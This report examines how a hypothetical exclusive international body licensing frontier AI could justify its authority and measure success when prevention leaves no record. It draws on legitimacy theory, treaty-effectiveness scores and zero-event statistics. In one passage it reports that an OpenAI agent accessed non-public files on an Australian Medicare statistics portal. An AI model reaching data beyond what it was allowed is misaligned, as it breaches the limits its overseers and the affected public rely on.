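# How an AI safety institution can show that it works when success means no catastrophe

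## Why prevention leaves no record of success

An AI safety institution is an organisation whose job is to keep artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. It may test models before release, write technical standards, investigate accidents, or decide who may build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI. This report concerns catastrophic harms. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about three major threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

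No large-scale AI catastrophe has happened yet, and an institution that prevents one will have nothing to show afterwards. Public health has long had the same problem. *The paradox of prevention* notes that a grateful patient knows the doctor's name, while hardly anyone could name the epidemiologists who find the cause of a disease. An agency that stops a catastrophe before it begins can't list its successes the way a fire brigade can list the fires it put out, so the people who fund it or live under its rules have to judge it some other way.

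### How a quiet year misleads

Successful prevention makes a danger look smaller than it was, so the prevention and the body responsible for it come to look unnecessary. This effect is called the preparedness paradox. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) gives the example of a pandemic that early testing, quarantine and local lockdowns stop before it spreads. The people who put up with the measures never see the pandemic, and some start to doubt that one was coming. The same post mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. One reason it never happened was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which states cut back ozone-depleting chemicals.

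An institution that does nothing looks successful as long as no catastrophe occurs. In an old joke, tiger repellent is sold in New York City, and the absence of tigers is taken as proof that it works. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster*, a personal blog post, uses the joke to argue that an overblown response and a successful one leave very similar traces.

Whether a danger was serious and whether the institution did anything about it are separate questions. Three of the four possible combinations end in calm:

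| | The danger was serious | The danger was slight |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution works** | Calm | Calm |
| **The institution does nothing** | Catastrophe, sooner or later | Calm |

Even a useless institution facing a serious danger can go years without a catastrophe by luck. How strongly those years suggest that an institution works depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been in each of them without the institution.

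The Year 2000 problem is the standard example of how long it can remain unclear whether prevention was needed. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and so risked reading 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments repaired what they could, and little broke when the date came. The Quiet Babylon post reports that a cursory search of press articles found no agreement on whether the repairs had averted a crisis or the fear had been ridiculous all along, and that few people had bothered to ask. A commenter on *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is certain that the problem was real and that people fixed it. Neither source is a study. The faulty code certainly existed, so the danger was real, but that doesn't establish how much damage the code would have done if no one had repaired it.

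The LessWrong commenter adds that early action only seems useful when it softens a disaster, which means it has partly failed. If that is right, an agency earns more credit for containing a visible accident than for preventing one, and a director worried about next year's budget has some reason to prefer the accident.

Many people call this problem the "prevention paradox", which causes confusion because the term already had another meaning. It goes back to the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's *Strategy of prevention* (1981). *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* states his idea as it is now usually understood: for some diseases, most of the burden comes from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people each have a 10% chance of falling ill and 95,000 people each have a 1% chance. The high-risk group produces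 500 cases and the low-risk group 950, about two thirds of the total. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* gives a second formulation, in which a measure can bring large benefits to a population but offer little to each person who takes part. It adds that public support for such a measure may be weak as a result.

Rose's paradox and the tiger repellent have little in common beyond weak support. Rose's paradox concerns where the cases of a disease arise and who gains from preventing them, so it would hold even if everyone could see exactly how many lives a programme had saved. "Preparedness paradox" is the more exact name for the effect that troubles a safety institution, although General Omar Bradley used the phrase differently at a congressional hearing in 1949, for the conflict between the ruinous cost of military readiness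 and the need to be ready.

### The licensing body

The preparedness paradox mostly threatens the budget of an agency whose members all chose to join. If the agency also governs people who never agreed to it, the paradox calls its authority into question. A hypothetical example is an international licensing body, run by a few founding states, that licenses frontier AI development and shuts most states out of it. No company may train a model above a set level of capability without the body's licence. Only the founding states appoint its inspectors and vote on its decisions.

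It still burdens those governments. Their companies must ask permission from a board on which they have no seat, and their citizens may have to wait for systems that others use, or never get them. Something similar happened on a small scale in June 2026, when a US government directive required the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concern about a reported way around a safeguard. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, including users in other countries, who had no vote in the government that gave the order. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes the episode and notes that it raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it.

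The excluded states would also bear the consequences of the licensing body's failures. Bengio told the Security Council that the risks of frontier AI are global and that individual countries cannot contain them. Biometric Update also reports a mild example of harm crossing borders. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, another American company, had accessed non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, though a later government review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. If the licensing body mistakenly approved a far more dangerous system, the damage could just as easily occur in a country that had no part in the approval.

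### What exists in late November 2026

No international body has the power to grant or refuse a licence to build an AI model. The main international arrangements on AI are forums, declarations, a human rights treaty and a planned line of communication between two governments.

The UN General Assembly established two bodies in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their purpose as assessing evidence and building agreement across countries. The Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. According to Biometric Update, unsettled questions include who will have the power to enforce any rules and which countries will have a say in setting them.

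The closest thing to a proposal for an agency with enforcement powers came on 21 September 2026, when 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore a new institution. Its tasks could include writing standards, making it possible to verify compliance, and calling governments together once a system passes an agreed level of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves that level undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. An institution inside the UN framework would presumably be open to all member states, so it would be nearly the opposite of the licensing body.

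The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on less. In September they decided to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Its details were still open on 19 November, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. At the same summit, Donald Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two men had agreed on the principle of keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but this agreement does not provide for inspectors.

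Other agreements have a different subject or no means of enforcement:

- On 9 November several governments and seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed independent evaluations and better incident reporting at a meeting that the French president convened. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué.
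- The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* called the first legally binding international agreement of its kind, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- The ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November do form a small club, but News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) makes clear that its business is the security of supply chains.

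Governments are already arguing about exclusion, though no licensing body exists yet. In late November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on the non-military uses of AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions; Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) gives the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. Vedomosti reports that the text stresses the importance of preventing a handful of companies and states from monopolizing AI. Russia has its own reasons for sponsoring such a text, and some of the 79 may have cared mainly about the passages on access for developing countries. Still, much of this majority would oppose from the start a body that gave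 a few governments control of frontier AI.

### By what right

The licensing body would need legitimacy from those states, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes them. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. Disputes over the World Trade Organization are usually about whether it has the right to rule, not how many people believe it does.

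A right to rule requires more from people than agreement with a particular decision. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, people subject to a legitimate institution have reasons to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of each rule. Club members have such a reason because they agreed to the club's rules. The excluded states made no such agreement, so the licensing body must offer them a different reason.

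Public belief matters too. Buchanan and Keohane argue that multilateral institutions thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate. Because of the preparedness paradox, the public's belief in an institution can differ from whether it has a good claim to rule. After ten uneventful years, the public could stop believing in an effective licensing body that has such a claim and still believe in a useless one that has none.

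In *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2006) distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, "government by the people", rests on trust that government responds to the preferences of the governed. Output legitimacy, "government for the people", rests on trust that its policies will generally be effective solutions to their common problems. An institution can claim rightful authority on the first basis if those it governs participate or consent, and on the second if it solves their common problems.

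The licensing body has almost no input legitimacy with an excluded state, which neither consented nor takes part. It has to rely on output legitimacy, arguing that the licences prevent a catastrophe that would have reached that state too. Scharpf holds that the need for justification grows with the importance of the interests a policy overrides, so the argument has to be a strong one when the interest is control over such an important technology.

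Scharpf's account raises two further difficulties for the licensing body. Democracies let independent central banks and regulators make policy without a popular vote, but a later majority can change the ordinary legislation they operate under, whereas an excluded state cannot repeal the licensing body. Scharpf also favours letting groups of EU member states go ahead without the rest, but the solutions he has in mind apply only to the group's members, while the licensing body's rules reach well beyond its own. He writes of national democracies that good performance on one dimension does not fully make up for deficits on another, and it is hard to see why that trade-off should be easier between states.

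In *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, Steffek (2015) argues that output legitimacy has a democratic side, which a defender of the licensing body might welcome. Output legitimacy, which he distinguishes from effectiveness, depends on whether an organisation serves the global public interest. To do that, the organisation must be able to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions. Some insulation from political pressure may help. But Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume citizens have and never engage with the interests that citizens actually express. A body would clearly risk this if it told excluded states that it was acting for their own good and gave them no way to respond.

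In a footnote replying to critics, Scharpf warns that output legitimacy is not the same as "output satisfaction". People may be pleased with a policy, or with a decade free of catastrophe, even though the institution has earned no authority from it. Anyone arguing from output legitimacy has to identify structures and procedures that will generally produce policies in the common interest.

This partly helps a body with no results to show, because its structures exist from the first day. Long before there is any record of catastrophes avoided, an outsider can find out who may block a licence, whether the inspectors depend on the companies they inspect, and which court could overturn a decision. The "generally" in Scharpf's formula is harder to establish. The claim that a set of procedures will usually lead to good decisions is a prediction about how people will behave under them, and an organisation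 chart does not prove it. An excluded state can also accept the prediction and still object that another feasible arrangement, perhaps one that gave it a seat, would have prevented just as much.

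## Stating a claim that could turn out false

Suppose the licensing body tells the states it excludes that it keeps the world safe. A quiet year fits that statement, and so does a bad one, since officials can always reply that the year would have been worse without them. A claim that someone could test has to name the event, the period, the mechanism that makes the event less likely, the alternative the body compares itself with, and the observations that would count against it. An invented example:

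> In each year from 2030 to 2039, an AI incident that kills more than 100,000 people will be less likely under our licences than under an agency in which every UN member state had a vote, because we inspect every training run above the threshold and decide on each licence within 30 days. We will withdraw this claim if more than two unlicensed runs above the threshold take place in any three years, or if our decisions take longer than 60 days on average.

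The choice of which events to count can decide the result in advance. This claim covers two of the three threats that Bengio described to the Security Council, misuse and loss of control, and only when they kill people. It leaves out concentration of power, which a body run by a few governments might well make worse. The period matters too, because exclusion may work for a while and then fail. An excluded state might need eight years to build its own chips and data centres, so a report covering only the first five years would miss the development most likely to count against the body.

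Catastrophe is too rare to make a good test, and one could happen in even an effective institution's first year. The last sentence of the claim therefore names two things that happen more often and that outsiders could count. Both follow from how the institution is supposed to reduce risk. For example, if unlicensed runs are common, inspecting the licensed ones can't be doing much to keep the risk down.

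### Rules issued, behaviour changed, risk reduced

Political scientists distinguish three kinds of result when they study international regimes, which are the rules and organisations states use to manage a common problem. Squatrito and Lundgren use "policy output" for the policies an organisation produces, "policy outcome" for changes in the behaviour of those it targets, and "policy impact" for its success in solving the problem. The licensing body's output would be its standards and licensing decisions. An outcome would be a company postponing a training run or adding a safeguard in response. The impact would be a lower probability of catastrophe.

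Output is the easiest to measure. Squatrito, Lundgren and colleagues propose five dimensions for it in *The Performance of International Organizations*: the volume, type, instrument, target and orientation of policies. They argue that an organisation unable to adopt new policy cannot solve the problem that led states to create it. That is true of the licensing body too, but it could adopt many rules without changing anyone's behaviour.

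In *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Helm and Sprinz measure something between a treaty's rules and its final impact, because the rules may fail or be ignored by states, and reliable data on the impact are often missing or long delayed. For acid rain they use cuts in emissions, which follow fairly directly from a treaty and have a known connection to the damage. AI has no such quantity yet. Nobody can say how far one unlicensed training run raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, whereas scientists can estimate how much sulphur an ecosystem can take before it suffers significant harm. The licensing body would have to argue separately for the link between unlicensed runs and catastrophe.

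### Why high compliance can mean little

The public often sees changes in behaviour reported as a compliance rate. If the licensing body announced that 98% of companies had followed its rules, most people would take it as a sign of success.

Some scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept the finding but doubt the conclusion, because states choose which treaties to make. Most treaties are easy to comply with because they ask for only modest departures from what the parties would have done anyway.

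In their analogy, a school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals don't matter. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

For treaties, the equivalent of what she failed to measure is "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because treaties differ in depth, one that states often break may still change their behavior more than one they always keep. The interim agreement from the first SALT talks between the United States and the Soviet Union was shallow. It froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it was building. The Washington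 Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much deeper. Downs and colleagues report that scholars consider it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and also the one with the most compliance problems. For example, two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000.

The Montreal Protocol, which the ozone example treats as successful prevention, is a harder case. Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before ratification, and they cite a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluding that the treaty formalized reductions polluters were ready to make voluntarily. Producers may have cut early because they saw the treaty coming, in which case it deserves some credit. Downs and colleagues were also writing in 1996, so they couldn't assess what the treaty achieved in later decades. Still, states' compliance with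 the treaty is weak evidence that it saved the ozone layer.

The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each state set its own target for cutting emissions. Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2023) write in *Global Governance* that states comply well with the targets they chose, but that all the targets together fall short of the agreement's goals.

A licensing rule would be shallow if it required only the safety tests that companies already ran. To show otherwise, the institution would need a record of what companies were planning before the rule took effect. Where no proper estimate of such plans exists, Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when a treaty was signed or the trend in the years before it. Both are unreliable in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

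### A score for effectiveness

Helm and Sprinz combine these ideas in a formula that has become known as the Oslo-Potsdam score:

effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime outcome) / (collective optimum − no-regime outcome)

The no-regime outcome is what would have happened without the institution, and the collective optimum is what a perfect institution would have achieved. An institution that changed nothing scores 0, and one that did everything possible scores 1.

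Helm and Sprinz apply the formula to European emissions of sulphur dioxide between 1980 and 1993, the period of the Helsinki Protocol, whose parties promised cuts of at least 30%. Emissions across the region fell by 49%. Experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41% with no regime, and Helm and Sprinz calculated an optimum of 62%. The score is therefore (49 − 41) / (62 − 41), or about 0.38. The published figure is 0.39, presumably because it uses unrounded inputs. If the experts were right, the region as a whole would have beaten the 30% target without any treaty, so looking only at compliance would have overstated the protocol's effect.

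These figures include countries that did not sign the protocol. Helm and Sprinz count them because they also affect the region's air, and leaving them out could seriously bias the result. A licensing body that reported only on companies in its founding states would make the same mistake, since it would leave out the states most likely to build frontier AI outside its rules.

Both reference points are estimates, however. The no-regime figure came from interviews with officials, environmental groups and academics. Where these differed from the judgement of a long-standing expert on the regime, the researchers averaged the two. If the true no-regime figure were 46% and the optimum stayed the same, the score would fall by half, to 0.19. The optimum depends on how fast damage grows with pollution. Helm and Sprinz assumed that it grows with the square of the excess over what ecosystems can tolerate.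 They calculate that if it grew linearly, the optimum would be 76% and the score 0.24.

*The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, by Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, sets out and answers a broader criticism from Oran Young, a scholar of international regimes. Young calls the collective optimum "an essentially contested concept", because people disagree about what the best outcome would be. He also objects that an institution could score highly on its own problem while its side effects left the world worse off. This objection would apply to the licensing body if it prevented accidents by concentrating power.

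Hovi and colleagues concede much of this. Their main defence is that an estimate with a constant error can still show whether an institution has become more or less effective, because the error affects both measurements equally. They also warn against treating an institution's official targets as the optimum, which would again confuse compliance with effectiveness. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues that the score does not deal adequately with time, which is a serious gap if the harm from exclusion takes years to appear.

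Even with a perfectly reliable score, an excluded state would have only part of its answer, because the score measures improvement over having no institution. The licensing body could score 0.6 when an agency open to every state would have scored 0.7.

### What exclusion has to add

One of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions for legitimacy, comparative benefit, requires comparing an institution with its alternatives. The institution's right to rule comes into question if an alternative would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, and could be reached without excessive expense or disruption. The alternative must also be minimally acceptable morally, which for them means that it does not persistently violate the least controversial human rights.

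Read literally, this condition only requires the licensing body to do about as well as an inclusive body. But Buchanan and Keohane also say that the basic reason to accept a global institution's rules is that it provides benefits people can't get otherwise. If an inclusive body would prevent just as many catastrophes, an excluded state could get the same protection from it, plus a vote. So the licensing body has to do better than a feasible inclusive body to give that state a reason to accept its exclusion. This is a much harder test than doing better than nothing.

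Some invented numbers show how much harder:

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No body (the baseline risk) | 2.0% |
| Inclusive body | 1.2% |
| Exclusive body | 1.0% |

The exclusive body's director could truthfully say that it halves the risk, a reduction of 1.0 percentage point. But an inclusive body would have achieved 0.8 of that point. The 0.8 is a reason to have a licensing body of some kind, so the founders should defend excluding states with only the remaining 0.2, which on average means one fewer catastrophe in 500 years. That could be worth a great deal if a catastrophe would kill millions, but Buchanan and Keohane do not say how large a benefit has to be to count as significant.

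A small body might achieve the lower figure in several ways. If it licensed fewer developers, its inspectors could spend longer on each. Fewer governments would handle dangerous technical details, so leaks would be less likely. Its board might also decide faster and set stricter rules. Tallberg and colleagues offer some support for this last point when they write that multilateral negotiations typically end in the lowest common denominator, especially when agreement requires consensus. But that is partly an argument about voting rules, and an inclusive body could decide by majority or leave urgent cases to a small technical board. The small body should be compared with the best inclusive design that states could realistically set up, since comparing it with a poor one would unfairly favor the small body.

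Excluding states could also raise the risk. A state with no vote and no licences has less reason to respect the system and more reason to build frontier AI on its own. Suppose the exclusive body's 1.0% risk is made up of 0.7 points from licensed developers and 0.3 from programmes outside its control. If the outside risk doubled to 0.6, the total would be 1.3%, higher than the inclusive body's 1.2%. The exclusive body could still claim to have cut the risk by about a third, even though the world would be safer if it had admitted the other states.

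The licensing body would also have little to threaten those states with. Downs and colleagues model two states that agree to lower their tariffs, and show that deeper agreements need heavier punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two rounds of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The punishment in the model is a return to high tariffs, which means withdrawing cooperation. The licensing body can't withdraw cooperation from a state it never let in, so it would have to rely on outside pressure such as export controls on chips.

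If exclusion predictably drove states to build unlicensed systems, the licensing body would also fail the condition that Buchanan and Keohane call institutional integrity. They presume an institution illegitimate when its practices predictably undermine the goals it gives as its reason for existing.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may be legitimate despite failing one of their conditions if no feasible alternative exists, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it has the resources and the will to correct the fault. The founders might appeal to this exception by arguing that no inclusive body is feasible, since neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call to explore one. But an inclusive body may be infeasible only because the founders refuse to share their votes, in which case they are using their own choice as an excuse. Buchanan and Keohane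 also hold that when an institution could become significantly more effective but persistently fails to, this suggests that its leaders are either incompetent or not serious about its purpose.

A gap of 0.2 points between two estimates is small enough for an error to reverse. Some errors matter less than others, much as Hovi and colleagues say of their score. If AI is half as dangerous as analysts believe, all three figures might halve, and the exclusive body would still come out ahead. An error about how many excluded states will build their own systems matters more, because it would affect almost only the exclusive body's figure and could easily exceed 0.2 points.

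### Fixing the criteria in advance

After a decade without a catastrophe, everyone will be tempted to choose the standard that suits them. Officials could define the event so narrowly that nothing that happened counts, start the period after an early failure, or quietly drop the inclusive body from the comparison and claim the full 1.0 point. A critic who put the baseline risk at 2% in 2030 could say in 2040 that the danger was never serious. The body should therefore publish its criteria before the period it will judge by them, and invite the excluded states to put their own estimates on record at the same time.

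It also matters who writes the criteria. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and the power to penalize it if it doesn't. They observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. If the founders alone wrote the licensing body's criteria, the body would be accountable to the founders. Hovi and colleagues suggest that scientists, politicians, businesses and environmental groups could agree on a benchmark for the best possible performance even if they recommended completely different policies. Founders and excluded states might also agree on how many unlicensed runs would refute the body's claim, even if they disagreed about who should have a vote.

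The criteria will still need revision. Buchanan and Keohane insist that outsiders be able to contest the standards as well as the institution's performance against them, and a capability threshold that makes sense in 2030 may be meaningless by 2035. But an institution can also revise its criteria to escape a bad result. To guard against that, it can date each version, publish its reasons for every change, and apply new criteria only to later years. If it raised the threshold in 2035, it would still have to count the unlicensed runs of 2030 to 2034 under the old one.

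## What years without a catastrophe can prove

Suppose the licensing body published its criteria in 2030 and the world then went ten years without an AI catastrophe. The director would cite those years as evidence that the licences work. Medical statistics has a way to calculate how much such a record can show, because doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had.

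### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can't rule out a risk of death of up to about 3%. If an event has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave this rule in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons.

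If the event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no event in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to the rule's 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30. For ten years, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

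Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only yearly risks above roughly 26%. Ruling out a risk above 2%, the invented baseline risk used earlier, would take 149 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out a risk above 1% would take 299.

The body couldn't lower this limit by counting units smaller than years. Suppose it licensed 50 training runs a year and had no catastrophe in a decade. After those 500 runs, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at 0.6% per run. At 50 runs a year, that gives the same upper limit of 26% a year.

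The 26% figure is the highest risk that the record fails to exclude, not an estimate of the danger. The limit is higher when there is less evidence. It would be 63% after three quiet years, so a body that quoted it as an estimate would have its best case for a larger budget when it knew the least. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when used in later decisions, and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. Adding a 26% limit for misuse to a 26% limit for loss of control would give 52%, although ten years free of both put the limit for the two together at 26%.

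Here, "95% confidence" means that if the yearly risk were 26%, ten years without a catastrophe would occur only one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 26%. To calculate that probability, an observer also needs to estimate how probable each level of risk was before those ten years.

### Comparing two levels of risk

An excluded state mostly wants to know whether the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If it is 2%, the chance is about 82%. The likelihood ratio is 90/82, or about 1.1, in favour of the lower risk. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would now give the lower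 one a probability of 53%.

Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by the same amount, so it is easy to calculate how long the quiet must last before it favours the lower risk by ten to one:

| Yearly risks compared | Likelihood ratio after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 1.02 | about 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 1.1 | 227 |
| 1% and 10% | 2.6 | 25 |
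| 10% and 20% | 3.2 | 20 |

For small risks, the number of years is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the two annual risks, so the top row's comparison of the invented exclusive body with the invented inclusive one takes more than a thousand years. A catastrophe-free record can't settle, on any timescale that matters to the states left out, whether excluding them was worth it.

Years without a catastrophe are informative when one was otherwise likely to happen soon. If a forecaster had said in 2030 that each year carried an even chance of catastrophe, ten quiet years would discredit the forecast, because they would be more than 900 times as likely if the yearly risk were 1%. They would be much weaker evidence that the director's licences had reduced the risk, because it could have been 1% a year without them.

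### Danger and effectiveness together

After a decade without a catastrophe, nobody knows for certain how serious the danger was or whether the institution reduced it, so an observer has to estimate both at once. The starting numbers in the following illustration are invented.

Suppose that in 2030 the observer gives even odds that the danger is serious and, independently, even odds that the body is effective. A serious danger means a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, which an effective body cuts to 1%. A slight danger means a 0.1% risk each year, whatever the body does. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 25%.

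The observer then multiplies each 25% by the chance of ten quiet years under that combination. The chance is 90% if the danger is serious and the body effective, 35% if the danger is serious and the body useless, and 99% if the danger is slight. Next, the observer divides each product by the sum of all four to get the new beliefs. The last column shows how those beliefs would change if a catastrophe struck in the eleventh year.

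| | At the start | After ten quiet years | After a catastrophe in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger, effective body | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Serious danger, useless body | 25% | 11% | 76% |
| Slight danger, effective body | 25% | 31% | 2% |
| Slight danger, useless body | 25% | 31% | 2% |
| **Danger is serious (total)** | 50% | 39% | 96% |
| **Body is effective (total)** | 50% | 59% | 22% |

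(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The middle column shows the preparedness paradox. After a quiet decade, the combination of a serious danger and a useless body loses 14 points. About 11 of those points go to the two combinations in which the danger was slight, and only 3 go to the one in which the body prevented something. The observer therefore becomes more confident that the body works, but less confident that the danger was serious enough to need it. More than half of the 59% probability that the body is effective comes from the case in which it had almost nothing to do.

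Waiting longer doesn't help. The probability that the danger is serious and the body effective peaks at a little over 28% after about 16 quiet years, then falls to 24% after 50 years, lower than at the start, and to 17% after 100. Even an effective body leaves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe in this example, so the longer nothing happens, the better a slight danger explains it.

Two officials who start with different beliefs can end up further apart after watching the same quiet decade, even if both apply the same rule correctly. In 2030, an official in a founding state might be 80% sure that the danger is serious, while one in an excluded state puts it at 20%. Both give the body a 50% chance of being effective. After ten quiet years, the founder's belief that the body is holding back a serious danger rises from 40% to 52%, while the other official's stays at about 10%.

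Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence that the institution works if other evidence shows that the danger is serious. An observer who knew for certain that it was serious would go from 50% to 72% confidence in the institution over the same ten years. Near misses are one possible source of such evidence, since they happen far more often than catastrophes.

A catastrophe in year 11 would convince almost everyone that the danger was real and destroy most of the trust in the body. That response is right given these numbers, but it can be unfair. Even the effective body has about a 10% chance of a catastrophe within eleven years, so some good institutions would have to defend themselves after a disaster with little evidence beyond statistics.

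The example treats danger and effectiveness as independent, but a serious danger is probably harder to control than a slight one. It also leaves out the possibility that an institution is partly effective. Accounting for both would change the percentages, but a slight danger would still explain a decade without a catastrophe better than a serious danger that the institution had reduced.

### What engineers learned from software that must not fail

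Engineers have faced the same difficulty with the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

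If an engineer tests a program for a time t₀ without seeing it fail, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This assumes that the engineer started with no view about the failure rate, represented by a particular prior probability distribution. A test without failures therefore gives even odds that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing. To get even odds of a billion hours without failure, the engineer would first need a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is more than 114,000 years. By the same formula, ten years without a catastrophe under a licensing body would give even odds of another ten, but only a 10% chance of another ninety.

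Strong beliefs held before a test can shorten it, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand hours essentially has to believe the claim from the start. Similarly, a director who announced in 2040 that ten years without a catastrophe had shown the risk to be below 1% would mostly be repeating what the founders believed in 2030.

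A record of successful decisions has the same limit. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced a good enough product every time in n attempts. If nothing is known beforehand about the method's success rate, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the licensing body had approved ten systems and all ten had turned out to be safe, this probability would be 11/12, so the chance that the next approval was a mistake would be about 8%. They think the assumptions behind the formula are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways.

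Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but less than people tend to hope. Littlewood and Strigini find that a long test without failures and a developer's good record together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They returned to the subject in 2011 in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* and found their basic message still valid. Many readers thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. They denied this, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. For example, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made it more important to ask whether the simulation was trustworthy.

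### Starting from partial knowledge

Later researchers looked for ways to use prior evidence without exaggerating it. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly supply one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what there is evidence for, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some value. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

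Suppose that in 2030 an assessor is 90% confident that the yearly risk under the licensing body is at most 1%, and has no other opinion about the risk. To test the claim that the risk is below 2%, the method assigns the 90% to a risk of exactly 1% and the other 10% to a risk just above 2%, because years without a catastrophe are least able to distinguish that risk from a lower one. Ten years without a catastrophe raise confidence in the claim only from 90% to 91%. Reaching 95% takes 74 years, about half of the 149 that the rule of three requires, although the two kinds of confidence don't mean quite the same thing.

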